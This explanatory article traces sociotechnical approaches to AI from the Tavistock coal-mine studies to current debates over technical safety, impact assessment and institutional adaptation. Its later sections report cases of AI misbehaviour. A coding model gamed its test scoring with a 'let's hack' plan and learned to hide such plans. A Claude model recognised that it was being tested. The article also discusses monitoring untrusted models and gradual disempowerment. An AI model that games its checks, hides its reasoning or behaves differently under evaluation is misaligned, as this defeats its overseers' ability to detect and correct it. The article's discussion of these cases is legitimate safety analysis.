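# Sociotechnical approaches to developing advanced AI: combining capability research with societal impact assessment

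## What a sociotechnical approach to AI is

A sociotechnical approach to artificial intelligence treats the safety and value of an AI model as depending on both the model and the people, organisations and institutions that use it. Developers who take this approach study social effects while building more capable models, and try to use the findings to guide what they build and release. The idea began with research in British coal mines after the Second World War and reached AI mainly through work on biased algorithms.

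A sociotechnical system consists of a technology and the people, organisations and rules that together determine how the technology performs. In a hospital warning system, for example, the software raises an alert, but a nurse has to notice it, a doctor has to believe it, and staff need time for the extra work. The results therefore depend on staffing as well as the software.

### The coal-mining study

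The term "sociotechnical" comes from the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London research group founded by people who had treated soldiers during the Second World War and wanted to use their methods in industry. In 1951 two of its researchers, Eric Trist and the former miner Ken Bamforth, published a study of how mechanisation had changed work in coal mines. Britain depended on coal, and the government had recently nationalised the mines. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalled that productivity lagged behind mechanisation, absenteeism averaged 20 per cent and miners were leaving for factory jobs.

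Before the machines, small groups of miners managed themselves and handled the whole cycle of getting coal. The new "longwall" method extracted coal along one very long face and required many more men. Managers gave each man a single task and left the coordination to supervisors. The men now worked far apart and on different shifts, so no team completed the whole job. *Sociotechnical Systems*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the 1951 paper, describes the poor morale, infighting, blame and resistance that followed.

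Trist also had evidence from Bamforth, who had gone back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found that miners in one seam, the Haighmoor, had revived the old group organisation while working at a higher level of mechanisation. They swapped jobs and shifts with hardly any supervision, and had low absenteeism and high output. The mines' regional board stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in the 1951 paper, arguing that other miners would come to expect the same arrangement.

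In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two coal faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. These similarities address much of the objection that geology or the pull of factory wages could explain the trouble elsewhere. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and its own pay. On the "composite" face, 41 men formed a single team, split their pay equally and rotated through the tasks.

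| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Working time spent outside the production cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Production cycles behind schedule | 69% | 5% |
| Shifts missed through absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

Pay explains a good part of the difference. Management paid the conventional cutters by the yard, so the cutters did not much care about coal they left for the next group to dig out. The men who moved the conveyors earned extra for clearing coal that others had left, so they had little reason to object. Groups on that face spent about a quarter of all their working time on work that another group had made for them.

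Two faces are a small sample, and the output figures depend on the researchers' own estimates of what each face could yield. Worse haulage on the conventional face explains some of the gap, but the cutting equipment can't, because it was the same on both faces.

The Tavistock researchers first spoke of finding the best match between the social and technical sides of work. Trist's colleague Fred Emery later recast this as "joint optimisation", designing both sides together for the performance of the whole, on the view that perfecting either side alone makes the whole perform worse than it could. For example, a manager who looks only at the cutters' work will reward yards cut, and will get more yards cut but also more loose coal for the next shift to deal with. Emery reasoned that machines follow the laws of natural science while people have purposes of their own, so a designer cannot treat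 the workers as one more component. Mumford's *Socio-Technical Design* offers a simpler principle, which is to give the social and the technical equal weight whenever possible. That is a decent rule of thumb, but Emery's version doesn't require equal weight, because the best combination might need a lot of change on one side and very little on the other.

None of this changed much in the mines. Trist and a colleague reported the results to the National Coal Board in 1958. The Board did not dispute them, but it was busy closing uneconomic pits and did not want to disrupt its dealings with the union. Mumford describes a similar pattern in the 1970s, when many companies tried to reorganise along sociotechnical lines and few of the efforts lasted. The field's first evidence was fairly good, but the organisation best placed to use it did nothing with it. AI companies could likewise publish good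 social research and not act on it.

### More than "technology affects society"

In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a 2024 explainer from the research institute Data & Society, Chen and Metcalf hold that nobody can explain how a technology turns out by looking at technology or society alone, and that the explanation usually lies where the two meet. They distinguish this view from the truism that technology affects society, which treats the two as distinct things that sometimes act on each other.

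Someone who accepts only the truism can wait until a product is finished to study its effects. On the sociotechnical view, whether the product works at all depends partly on the people who will use it, so questions about them arise during development.

Their main example is SepsisWatch, a program at Duke University Hospital that uses machine learning to help staff spot sepsis, a deadly condition that is hard to diagnose. The designers had modelled the expertise of physicians. In practice nurses and technicians did most of the work of dealing with the program and interpreting what it produced. The tool also upset workflows and unspoken rules about who tells whom what to do, and staff had to patch these up before it could function properly. No accuracy test on patient records would have found that. (The case comes from a qualitative study of one hospital, so it can't tell us how much of the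 benefit came from the staff and how much from the model.)

A system also includes people its users never meet. OpenAI wanted to make the language model GPT-3 less likely to produce toxic text, so it hired an outsourcing firm in Kenya to label examples of such text for a filter. The firm's poorly paid workers had to read and label material about sexual abuse and violence. A test of the finished filter would show an improvement, but Chen and Metcalf also count the harm to the workers as a result of the system.

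The explainer does not reject technical analysis, which is still needed to find out whether code works and runs reliably under laboratory conditions. It treats "sociotechnical" as a method of observation and objects to people using the word as a synonym for "ethical". Yet it also concludes that developers stay responsible for their products after release, and the method alone does not support that conclusion. The coal-face figures show that work organisation affected output, but they don't establish who was responsible for fixing the problem. The explainer also gives no rule for where a system ends, which matters a good deal to anyone with a research budget.

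Chen and Metcalf's explainer mistakenly presents a private mine owner as the client in the coal story. In Trist's account, the industry was nationalised, and the researchers got into the colliery because Bamforth introduced them.

### Research, assessment, evaluation and audit

Capability research is work to extend or measure what AI models can do. A technical safety programme is research on making AI safe through the model and its technical safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, testing it, monitoring it, or studying its internal workings (interpretability). Societal impact assessment is a structured attempt to foresee or measure a system's effects on people, work, institutions and the environment.

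Capability research and societal impact assessment can overlap. For example, a test of whether a model can write working malware measures a capability, and a safety team may use the same test to decide what safeguards the model needs.

"Evaluation" is narrower than "assessment". *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) defines it as measuring a system's performance or impact. An evaluator typically picks a target, such as a risk of harm, turns it into something observable, measures it, and judges the result against some standard of what is fair or safe enough. Both choosing the target and judging the result involve values. Evaluation is first-party when the model's developer does it and third-party when anyone else does. An audit is broader than an evaluation, because an auditor may use evaluation results but can also look at how the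 organisation governs itself and what it has documented.

Societal impact assessment can draw on evaluations and also include forecasts of effects that nobody can measure yet. Assessments made after the fact rely on observing long, complicated processes, so causes are difficult to establish. Weidinger and colleagues point out that the results also arrive too late to guide the model being assessed. Forecasts are available earlier but depend on assumptions. For example, a researcher can estimate which tasks in an occupation AI could perform without learning whether the workers will get more done or lose their jobs.

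### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, also proposed the framework that the rest of this subject relies on most. They took its main idea from safety engineering. Engineers in industries that handled hazardous materials used to check each component for ways it might fail, then judge the whole system by the combined results. That works badly once software and people interact freely, because the combination can cause harm even when every part does what its designer intended. The framework therefore has three layers, each adding context that the previous one lacks. Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as their worked example.

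Capability evaluation tests the model or its parts in isolation, including its training data and its filters. For misinformation, evaluators measure how often the model produces false statements. They might check its output against Wikipedia or use a benchmark such as TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model repeats falsehoods it picked up from human writing. Automated tests like these are easy to repeat with each new version of a model, but they don't measure whether an output is harmful. For example, a generated video of a cat scuba diving is false but will fool almost nobody.

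Human interaction evaluation tests what happens when people use a model for a purpose, including whether they believe its false output and whether that output changes their views or actions. The results depend on who the people are, what they already think and how the application presents the material. For example, earlier research suggests that marking some content as false can make people more likely to believe unmarked content. Weidinger and colleagues want researchers to test whether labels on AI-generated content have the same effect, which testing the model alone could not reveal.

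Systemic impact evaluation studies effects on the economy, institutions, culture or environment, many of which appear only at scale. An evaluator might track public trust in the media across a whole population, or measure how much false synthetic material is in circulation. One study compared activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, between places with different levels of access to an AI system. The aim was to learn how the system was affecting the supply of human-written knowledge on the open web. Clear results are hardest to get at this layer, because trust in the media changes for many reasons, and the damage from a given model also depends on whether a country has fact-checking institutions that people listen to.

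The layers are neither ranked by importance nor sequential, so evaluators can work on all of them at once. Findings at one layer can also inform work at another. If a system works worse for some groups of users, that may foreshadow unequal effects across society, and the opinions of the people who label training data influence what the model does. However, the paper says that societal harms can only be measured after people have adopted a system and used it for a while. Before release, work at the systemic layer has to rely on forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies.

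Trist had also divided his subject into levels, from the single work group through the whole organisation to society at large. His lowest level included people, whereas Weidinger and colleagues start with the model alone. Their framework can therefore include the tests that AI companies already run, and most evaluations that existed in 2023 were of this kind. But a developer can also stop after capability testing and still describe the work in the framework's terms.

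### How the term entered AI safety

Fairness researchers were using the word "sociotechnical" before most people in AI safety were. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, describes as background the studies of bias in language models, in image recognition and in COMPAS, an algorithm for predicting whether offenders will commit further crimes. Fairness proved difficult to code in a way that held across settings, so researchers paid more attention to the settings. By 2019 Andrew Selbst and colleagues had published a paper on fairness and abstraction in "sociotechnical systems", which later writers on AI often cite.

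That research community is usually called AI ethics, and it focuses on injustice and present harms. The AI safety community, which focuses on risks from increasingly capable systems, developed separately over about thirty years. It grew out of more abstract worries about machines surpassing human intelligence, people losing control over decisions, and systems pursuing the wrong goal without limit. The two groups have often disagreed about priorities, sometimes with hostility.

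In 2023 the word "sociotechnical" began to appear in both. That July, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued in a *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate without a sociotechnical approach. Weidinger and colleagues published their framework in October. In November a two-day workshop at Stanford University brought together AI safety researchers and people who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics.

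According to Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT used that workshop to present a result from technical safety research that he had proved with Simon Zhuang. Suppose someone cares about ten separate things but can only measure seven, and sets a powerful optimiser to work on those seven. Under fairly mild assumptions, the optimiser will eventually produce outcomes that are arbitrarily bad by that person's own standards, because it keeps sacrificing the three unmeasured things to gain a little more of the rest. Hadfield-Menell then applied the same mathematics to ten people instead of ten things. Anyone whose interests the optimiser ignores ends up worse off, rather than just missing out on the benefits. Audience members replied that the proof treats the things people care about as independent, and that the conclusion may not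 follow if they are linked, as they often are in life. Even with that caveat, the result is a standard safety argument that supports a conclusion about who should have a say.

The research agenda by Curtis and colleagues grew out of separate conversations, mostly at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley. Their proposals include studying AI accidents in their social context, running experiments on which forms of public deliberation lead to robust agreement, and requiring feedback from a wide range of people before companies deploy powerful systems. They left out proposals that did not involve new research, such as changes to corporate structures. That is a fair way to limit a research agenda, but it leaves out the part of the problem that the coal researchers could not solve.

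The word "sociotechnical" got vaguer as it spread. Chen and Metcalf complain that official policy documents sometimes use it without defining it, and that some technologists have used it to label social problems as someone else's job, which is nearly the opposite of what Trist meant.

### What a developer has to do

A developer that wants to combine capability research with societal impact assessment has to share access to its models and usage data. The people who study social effects need to work with a model, preferably before release, when it is still easy to change. They also need records of how people use the model once it is deployed, which analysts usually examine in aggregate to protect privacy. For third-party evaluation to be of much use, evaluators outside the company need some of this access too.

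A sociotechnical approach to AI has to include studying its effects on people and institutions, with methods suited to the question. Developers can learn little from a high score on a factual benchmark about whether users will notice the remaining errors. They also can't rely on a survey of users to find out how a product affects people who never use it.

It also has to act on findings. A result might delay a release, change a safeguard or redirect the capability research, though a developer could reasonably decide that a particular result calls for no change. The people who make decisions about the model must see the evidence in time, and it must be able to change what they do. This requirement is the hardest of the three to verify from outside. Developers report tests, limits and safeguards in a system card, the document they publish with a model. Readers can see from the card what the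 developer tested, but it is much harder to find out what the developer would have done if the results had been different.

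## Arguments for and against relying on technical safety work alone

A developer could accept everything in the coal and sepsis cases and still think its safety researchers should work only on the model and its safeguards. The researchers would build a model that does what people intend, and governments, employers and schools would handle the rest.

Hardly anyone in the field says that technical work alone is enough. In a 2025 essay, *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper accused much of the AI safety community of concentrating on technical alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their operators intend. A commenter replied that practically every alignment researcher they could think of also talks about governance and about companies racing each other. Casper answered that he was going by how people act rather than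 what they say. The real disagreement is over how much of the work a developer can leave to others, and what happens if the others don't do it.

### What a technical programme covers

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole. The plan concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They sort the risks into four groups:

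- Misuse, where a user deliberately gets the system to do harm.
- Misalignment, where the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. For example, it might give a confident answer that survives human checking although it knows the answer is wrong.
- Mistakes, where the system does harm without realising it. An AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.
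- Structural risks, where many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

Shah and colleagues' plan covers only misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to make severe ones very unlikely. They leave out structural risks because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to create.

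To prevent misuse, the developer first tests whether the model has a dangerous capability. If it does, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, watches for suspicious use, limits access to vetted users and guards the model against theft. A "red team" then tries to get past these defences, with extra advantages because a real attacker might put in more effort.

A developer has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to try to train a model with the right goals, using other AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't check unaided. The second, in case that training fails, is to restrict the model's access and monitor its actions, as an employer might with an untrusted employee. The developer uses the results to build a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe.

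Shah and colleagues call all this "only half of the picture" and say that effective governance has to complement it, so they do not defend relying on technical work alone. Their plan does show what the usual division of labour leaves out. It sets aside mistakes and structural risks, the two groups that would have mostly covered the problems in the coal mines and around the sepsis tool.

### The Singapore Consensus in 2025 and 2026

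In April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), covers technical research on assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. It leaves out policy, though it describes technical solutions as necessary but not sufficient for AI to be safe.

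Their technical agenda already included "downstream impact assessment", covering effects on jobs, inequality, privacy and mental health, among others. They suggested field tests that start small and expand gradually, as drug trials do. They said much less about how society might cope with AI's effects, discussing it only in one short passage at the end.

A second meeting, in May 2026, produced a new edition that July. It still covers only technical research and still lists impact assessment, which the contributors now say current research greatly neglects. The bigger change is a fourth part on "societal resilience", meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from AI failures and misuse. The contributors added it because a growing number of incidents had convinced them that prevention was not enough.

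They also judged that existing methods could probably have prevented some of the recent incidents, and that market incentives had not been enough to make companies use those methods. This complicates the case for the further research the document lists, because inventing a better safeguard may not help much if companies leave a known one unused. But the document records expert consensus rather than measurements, so we can't tell from it what share of incidents could have been prevented.

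### Can tests of a model settle whether it is safe?

The three-layer framework borrowed from safety engineering the lesson that a system can do harm even when every part works as intended. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, build a fuller argument on that lesson and draw heavily on Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems. (AUC, the "area under the curve", is a common score for a model's accuracy.)

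Accidents can come from interactions among a system's parts, operators and managers. A test of a model examines only one part, so even a perfect result doesn't establish that the whole system is safe. Kroll and colleagues consider good scores for accuracy, fairness, robustness and alignment necessary for safety but not enough to establish it.

One example is a model that American health-care providers used to identify patients who needed extra care. It used the cost of each patient's past care to estimate how ill they were. Black Americans spend far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how much help they needed. The developers had worried about bias and still missed this. A model like this could predict costs very accurately and still do the same harm.

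They also describe how Boeing persuaded regulators to accept a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner by arguing that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. But the airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody had explained to the pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. An AI company does something similar when it offers a benchmark score as evidence that a model is safe to use in a hospital.

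*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. "Downstream" safety, the traditional kind, assesses a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that setting includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. "Upstream" safety concerns the general model, whatever its application, and includes checking whether it can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

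*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about deliberate misuse. A phishing email tricks someone into opening a harmful attachment, but its text may be only a note that a project deadline is close and a request to read the attached file. The danger is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the email never sees, so the only way to make the model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all.

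A student's question raises the same difficulty, since the model can't tell whether it is homework. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly at the places where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of blocked websites, which have been improving for a couple of decades.

They say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias, and that a few kinds of output, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also say that training and testing models is useful.

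Another of their examples has held up less well. In 2024 they thought that language models gave would-be bioterrorists little help, because information about pathogens was already on the internet and the hard steps were in the laboratory. By 2026, according to the second Singapore edition, models had outperformed PhD-level experts on some tests of such knowledge, and several developers could no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. The point about context still holds, since an innocent question about growing cells looks much like a dangerous one. But if a model can help with the hard steps, model-level safeguards are more valuable than they seemed in 2024.

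Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements for or against either don't help. This seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor more or less concede it in their list of exceptions.

A technical programme can include more than the model itself. DeepMind's plan includes restricted access and monitoring, which supply some of the context that a single request lacks. A developer that has vetted a virologist knows something about why the virologist is asking. As Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out, an analyst who can look back over hundreds of requests from one account has far more information than a model answering one of them. So their argument works well against a developer that relies on training its model to refuse, but less well against a programme as broad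 as DeepMind's.

A harder problem for the critics is that some failures begin inside the model, where a study of social effects would probably miss them. *The Singapore Consensus* describes an AI system that looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored. It wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning, then produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. When its developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to hide them. Interviews with programmers who used the system might have found them quite happy with it. Catching the behaviour required reading the model's reasoning, which was no longer enough once the model had learned to conceal its plans.

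Models can also behave differently when they notice they are being tested. The 2026 edition reports that when Apollo Research evaluated one of Anthropic's Claude models, the model often remarked that it was in a test. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. This partly supports the critics, because the model's behaviour depends on its setting, and a test is one such setting. But the remedies are technical, because a better understanding of hospitals won't produce more realistic tests or show what is happening inside the model.

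The term "sociotechnical" can also be so broad that it gives a researcher no guidance. Kroll and colleagues use an "intentionally broad" definition of an AI system that includes its data, software and user interface, as well as procurement, incentives, cultural beliefs and "political-economic forces". A team of three people with six months can't study all of that, and after any accident someone will be able to find a cause on the list.

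System safety offers a workable rule for deciding where a system ends, which Chen and Metcalf's account lacked. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, such as a patient dying of an untreated infection, and then includes only as much of the organisation as is needed to trace how those losses could happen. The rule works best when people already know which losses they fear.

The method also draws heavily on lessons from past disasters. Kroll and colleagues quote the aviation saying that checklists are "written in blood", and they reject questions about the risk of hypothetical future AI as a distraction from existing systems. They sensibly advise appointing senior people with responsibility for safety, examining near misses, and rewarding the "curmudgeons" who keep finding fault. But if one accident could be catastrophic, a safety programme has to include some hypothetical questions.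 Shah and colleagues limit their paper to severe harms because nobody can wait for such a harm to happen before deciding how to prevent it.

### Who decides what "safe" means?

Even if a developer could test a model in every setting where people would use it, it would still need to know what counts as a good result. Lazar and Nelson wrote *AI safety on whose terms?* in 2023, when large AI companies were funding safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that handled harms from their existing products. The British government had just committed £100 million to a taskforce on the most capable models. By choosing which dangers to work on, people were also choosing whose problems would get attention first.

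The argument against relying on technical work alone is that "safe" and "beneficial" involve choices between people's interests, that people reasonably disagree about those choices, and that knowing how to build a model gives nobody special authority to settle the disagreements. On this view, engineers can't set the goals alone. At the Stanford workshop that Valenzuela and Harding describe, Lazar said that the best hope of setting goals such as "safety" was to combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

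Other speakers there showed how a choice about values can be mistaken for a technical one. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, of the University of Connecticut, argued that alignment research wrongly assumes there is a single set of human wants that an AI system could match. Nathan Lambert, of the research institute AI2, examined a common training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to score well on those predictions. Lambert pointed out that the method assumes people's preferences are stable over time and independent of context, and that different people's preferences can be added together. Any of these assumptions might be a reasonable simplification, but each affects whose wishes count.

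Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) had made a related argument about fairness. Programmers routinely use abstraction, which means treating a component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. This is normally good practice, but it goes wrong if the ignored details include the social setting that makes an outcome fair or unfair. They named five "traps" that result:

- The framing trap is to leave out part of the system that determines the outcome. A developer might check that a model's predictions about defendants are fair, but not how judges use them.
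- The portability trap is to reuse a tool in a setting it was not designed for, such as a hiring filter trained on one country's school grades and used in another.
- The formalism trap is to treat a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of a social idea. A bank might equalise its loan approval rates and call the result fair, although rejected applicants have no way to appeal.
- The ripple effect trap is to ignore how a tool changes the place it enters. If a school starts using software to detect AI-written essays, honest students may start writing worse to avoid suspicion.
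- The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must be a piece of technology. A clinic might buy a model that predicts missed appointments when its patients really need a bus.

The first of these is especially relevant to companies that combine several models. *Science and Technology Studies*, a set of online teaching notes on the traps, points out that components that each look fair in isolation don't necessarily make a fair system.

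A defender of technical work can fairly reply that some goals are not very contested. Few people want a model that deceives its operators or helps someone start a pandemic. DeepMind's plan covers only severe harm, which avoids much of the disagreement but not all of it, because someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and who bears the burden of the safeguards. For instance, if a developer removes a model's knowledge of virology, students and medical researchers lose access to it too.

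A more important reply is that whoever sets the goals will need a model that follows them. A citizens' assembly could agree on how an AI system should behave, but its decision would achieve little if nobody knew how to train a model to behave that way. Shah and colleagues similarly say that methods for aligning a model to any chosen target would give governments a tool for regulation. On this view, technical work should come first, or at least shouldn't wait for political agreement.

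*The Singapore Consensus* partly agrees with the critics. It describes disagreement about how AI should behave as "fundamentally unsolvable", then suggests that developers borrow accepted ways of handling disagreement, such as voting. Researchers can study voting rules, but somebody still has to choose the rule and decide who gets a vote, and these are more of the choices that worried Lazar and Nelson. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is more concrete. It proposes formal channels for dissent before, during and after any decision about a system's values, so that the people affected can object to the choice as well as the product.

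Lazar and Nelson claim that only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. Their argument doesn't support a claim this strong. The premises show that engineers should not choose the goals alone, but not who should choose them or what to do if the public prefers something dangerous. They also give no reason to think that a fairly chosen goal is any easier to build into a model.

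### When the model works and the institutions don't

Weyl, Evans and White (2026) argue in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* that even a model that follows agreed goals could do serious harm in a society that is not ready for it. They say that besides fitting models to people's values, we need "reverse alignment", which means redesigning institutions, norms, skills and rules so that society can use AI safely and share the benefits widely. They complain that spending on this work is a tiny fraction of what goes into making AI more capable.

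Critics of relying on technical safety work alone expect three kinds of failure if nobody assesses societal impact. In the first, AI reorganises work faster than people can retrain, bargain or move, so output grows without making most people more secure. In the second, AI makes text, images and code much easier to produce, but people have no more time to check them, and organisations automate decisions they can't justify. In the third, AI makes governments and large companies better at monitoring people, and power becomes more concentrated unless rights of appeal and civil liberties keep up.

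None of these requires a model to disobey anyone. The best evidence in the article comes from an older technology, India's digital identity system, Aadhaar. Aadhaar and the payment and document services built around it helped hundreds of millions of people without bank accounts get access to financial services, and let the government pay benefits directly. Aadhaar also cut some of the poorest people off from food rations and pensions when it failed to confirm who they were. This was partly a technical failure, but the harm was so serious because an institution had made food depend on the identity check. Testing only the matching software would have revealed an error rate, but not that an error could leave someone without food.

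Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slower process in a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment". Companies and governments look after people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of those roles, companies and governments have less reason to serve people's interests. Each company replaces a few workers and each ministry automates a few decisions to avoid falling behind. People could end up with little influence over the economy, the culture or the state, even if no AI system tried to seize power. In DeepMind's scheme, this would be a structural risk.

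The argument assumes that people have influence mostly because they are needed, which is open to doubt. Pensioners in many democracies do little paid work but still have plenty of political influence because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that elections are only as strong as the institutions behind them, and that no past case shows whether those institutions would survive without depending on human labour.

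Casper argues that alignment is sufficient for safety only if no catastrophe comes from the interaction of many systems and if the people who control AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He compares this with nuclear technology, where the "alignment problem" is practically solved. Power stations reliably make electricity and bombs reliably destroy cities, but the danger of nuclear war remains for institutional reasons. He adds that progress on alignment can increase some risks, because it speeds up AI development and makes systems more useful to people who want to misuse them.

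One careful developer also can't control what others release. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. The 2026 Singapore edition estimates that models anyone can download trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months. Users can often remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. A leading developer's precautions may therefore give society some months to prepare, but the delay helps only if people use it.

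Bernardi and colleagues describe three points at which society can act once a dangerous capability is available. To defend against phishing, a company can make attacks harder to attempt by keeping its staff's contact details private. It can make them less likely to succeed by training staff to spot suspicious messages and limiting who can open sensitive files. It can also limit the damage from a successful attack, for example by keeping false documents on its servers so that a thief cannot trust what was stolen. The researchers recommend these measures as a complement to safeguards on the model.

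The most serious objection to relying on institutions is that they may be too slow. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030 and that AI systems will then automate AI research, speeding up their own development. That could leave very little time to notice a problem and respond. Weyl and colleagues compare the changes they want to those that accompanied industrialisation and electrification, which they say took decades of deliberate investment. If both groups are right, much of the institutional work will come too late for the most dangerous period, whereas a developer can put a new safeguard into its next model.

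The article's historical examples don't remove this worry. Weyl and colleagues cite five cases, including the American reforms of the Progressive Era and the Bretton Woods system, which 44 countries created to stabilise the world economy. The reforms came after decades of concentrated industrial power, and Bretton Woods after a depression and two world wars. All five cases are at least partial successes, so they show that societies can adapt, but not how often societies fail to adapt or whether they adapt in time.

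The speed of AI development is also a reason to start early on the work that takes longest. DeepMind's researchers accept that they have to prepare for severe harms before there is clear evidence of them, and the same reasoning applies to a public health agency or a court. Rapid development rules out waiting to see how AI affects society before fixing institutions.

Another commenter on Casper's essay argued that aligned AI would itself change the institutional problem, because people can solve most coordination problems by being smarter. Casper did not accept this, and the coal mines are one reason to doubt it. The National Coal Board set Trist's findings aside because it had other priorities, and a cleverer analysis might not have changed those priorities. But AI that could cheaply show how to reorganise a mine without upsetting the union might have helped a good deal, so the commenter's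 argument deserves some weight.

The commenter who had defended alignment researchers also compared alignment work to laboratory safety. Some laboratories study dangerous viruses under weak precautions, but it was still worth inventing strict ones. Some people should make the strict precautions cheap and easy to use, while others push laboratories to adopt them. This seems the right way to treat most of the dispute. Casper agrees that alignment methods should exist but objects to the share of attention they get, a much smaller disagreement than his essay first suggests.

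### A chart of the wider disagreement

Many of these arguments stem from disagreement over how much institutions will slow AI down. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) charted this disagreement in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026, when they announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation that will study AI's effects and the obstacles to them. The vertical axis shows how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the "bottlenecks" between a capable model and its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations take to change.

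People who think that superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks are at the top left. Kapoor and colleagues put many heads of AI companies there, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who share the assumption and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. People who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed, and want the technology to fit around them, are at the bottom right. The founders place STABL at the top right, with people who expect AI to be transformative and institutions to determine much of the result.

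STABL's founders use medicine to show the difference. Someone at the top left predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. Someone at the bottom right answers that the bottleneck is clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery. The founders agree about the trials but also want to ask whether regulators could speed them up without making them less safe. On risk, they similarly favour a broad set of defences that includes alignment, and they consider resilience the most neglected.

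The chart helps explain why people who fear AI and people who promote it can sound so alike. It is less fair to people in the top left, because it groups those who have ignored the bottlenecks with those who have thought about them and expect AI to overcome them. It also sorts people by what they believe, which may differ from what they work on. DeepMind's plan could go on either side of the chart, because it takes transformative AI very seriously and calls governance half of the picture, but leaves structural risks to others.

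Research could settle part of this disagreement. If AI systems can take over AI research, capabilities may advance faster than any institution can respond, and the case for putting technical safeguards first gets much stronger. STABL plans to test this regularly by giving AI agents long, open-ended research projects. In the first round, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. But the 2026 Singapore edition reports that developers already use their own models to build new ones and to automate some of the safety testing, so AI can speed up research a great deal before it can write a good paper alone.

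### The approaches compared

The approaches in the table study different things, so each tends to miss failures that another might catch. A developer could use all of them, but it would need different staff for each and a way to choose between conflicting recommendations.

| Approach | Unit studied | Failure feared | Evidence | Remedy | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety programme (Shah and colleagues) | The model and its technical safeguards | Misuse, or a model that knowingly acts against its developer's intent | Capability evaluations, red teaming, monitoring, interpretability | Better training, restricted access, security | Harm that no single user or system causes |
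| System safety (Kroll and colleagues) | The deployed system, with its operators and managers | Accidents in which every part works as specified | Accident investigations, analysis of hazards | Redesign of the whole system, senior safety staff | Deception inside the model, and disasters without precedent |
| Shared goal-setting (*AI safety on whose terms?*) | The choice of goals and who makes it | A model that serves some people at others' expense | Argument, and study of incentives and power | A wider say over what AI is for | Whether a model can be made to follow the chosen goals |
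| Reverse alignment and adaptation (Weyl and colleagues; Bernardi and colleagues) | The institutions that receive AI | A society that can't absorb even well-behaved models | Historical cases, scenarios of how harm might unfold | New rules, skills and public institutions | Harm that arrives faster than institutions can change |

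## Earlier attempts to join social research to frontier science

Public science funders paired social researchers with scientists long before AI companies tried it. Four of these attempts are documented well enough to show what resources the social researchers had and whether any scientists changed their work as a result.

### Collingridge's dilemma

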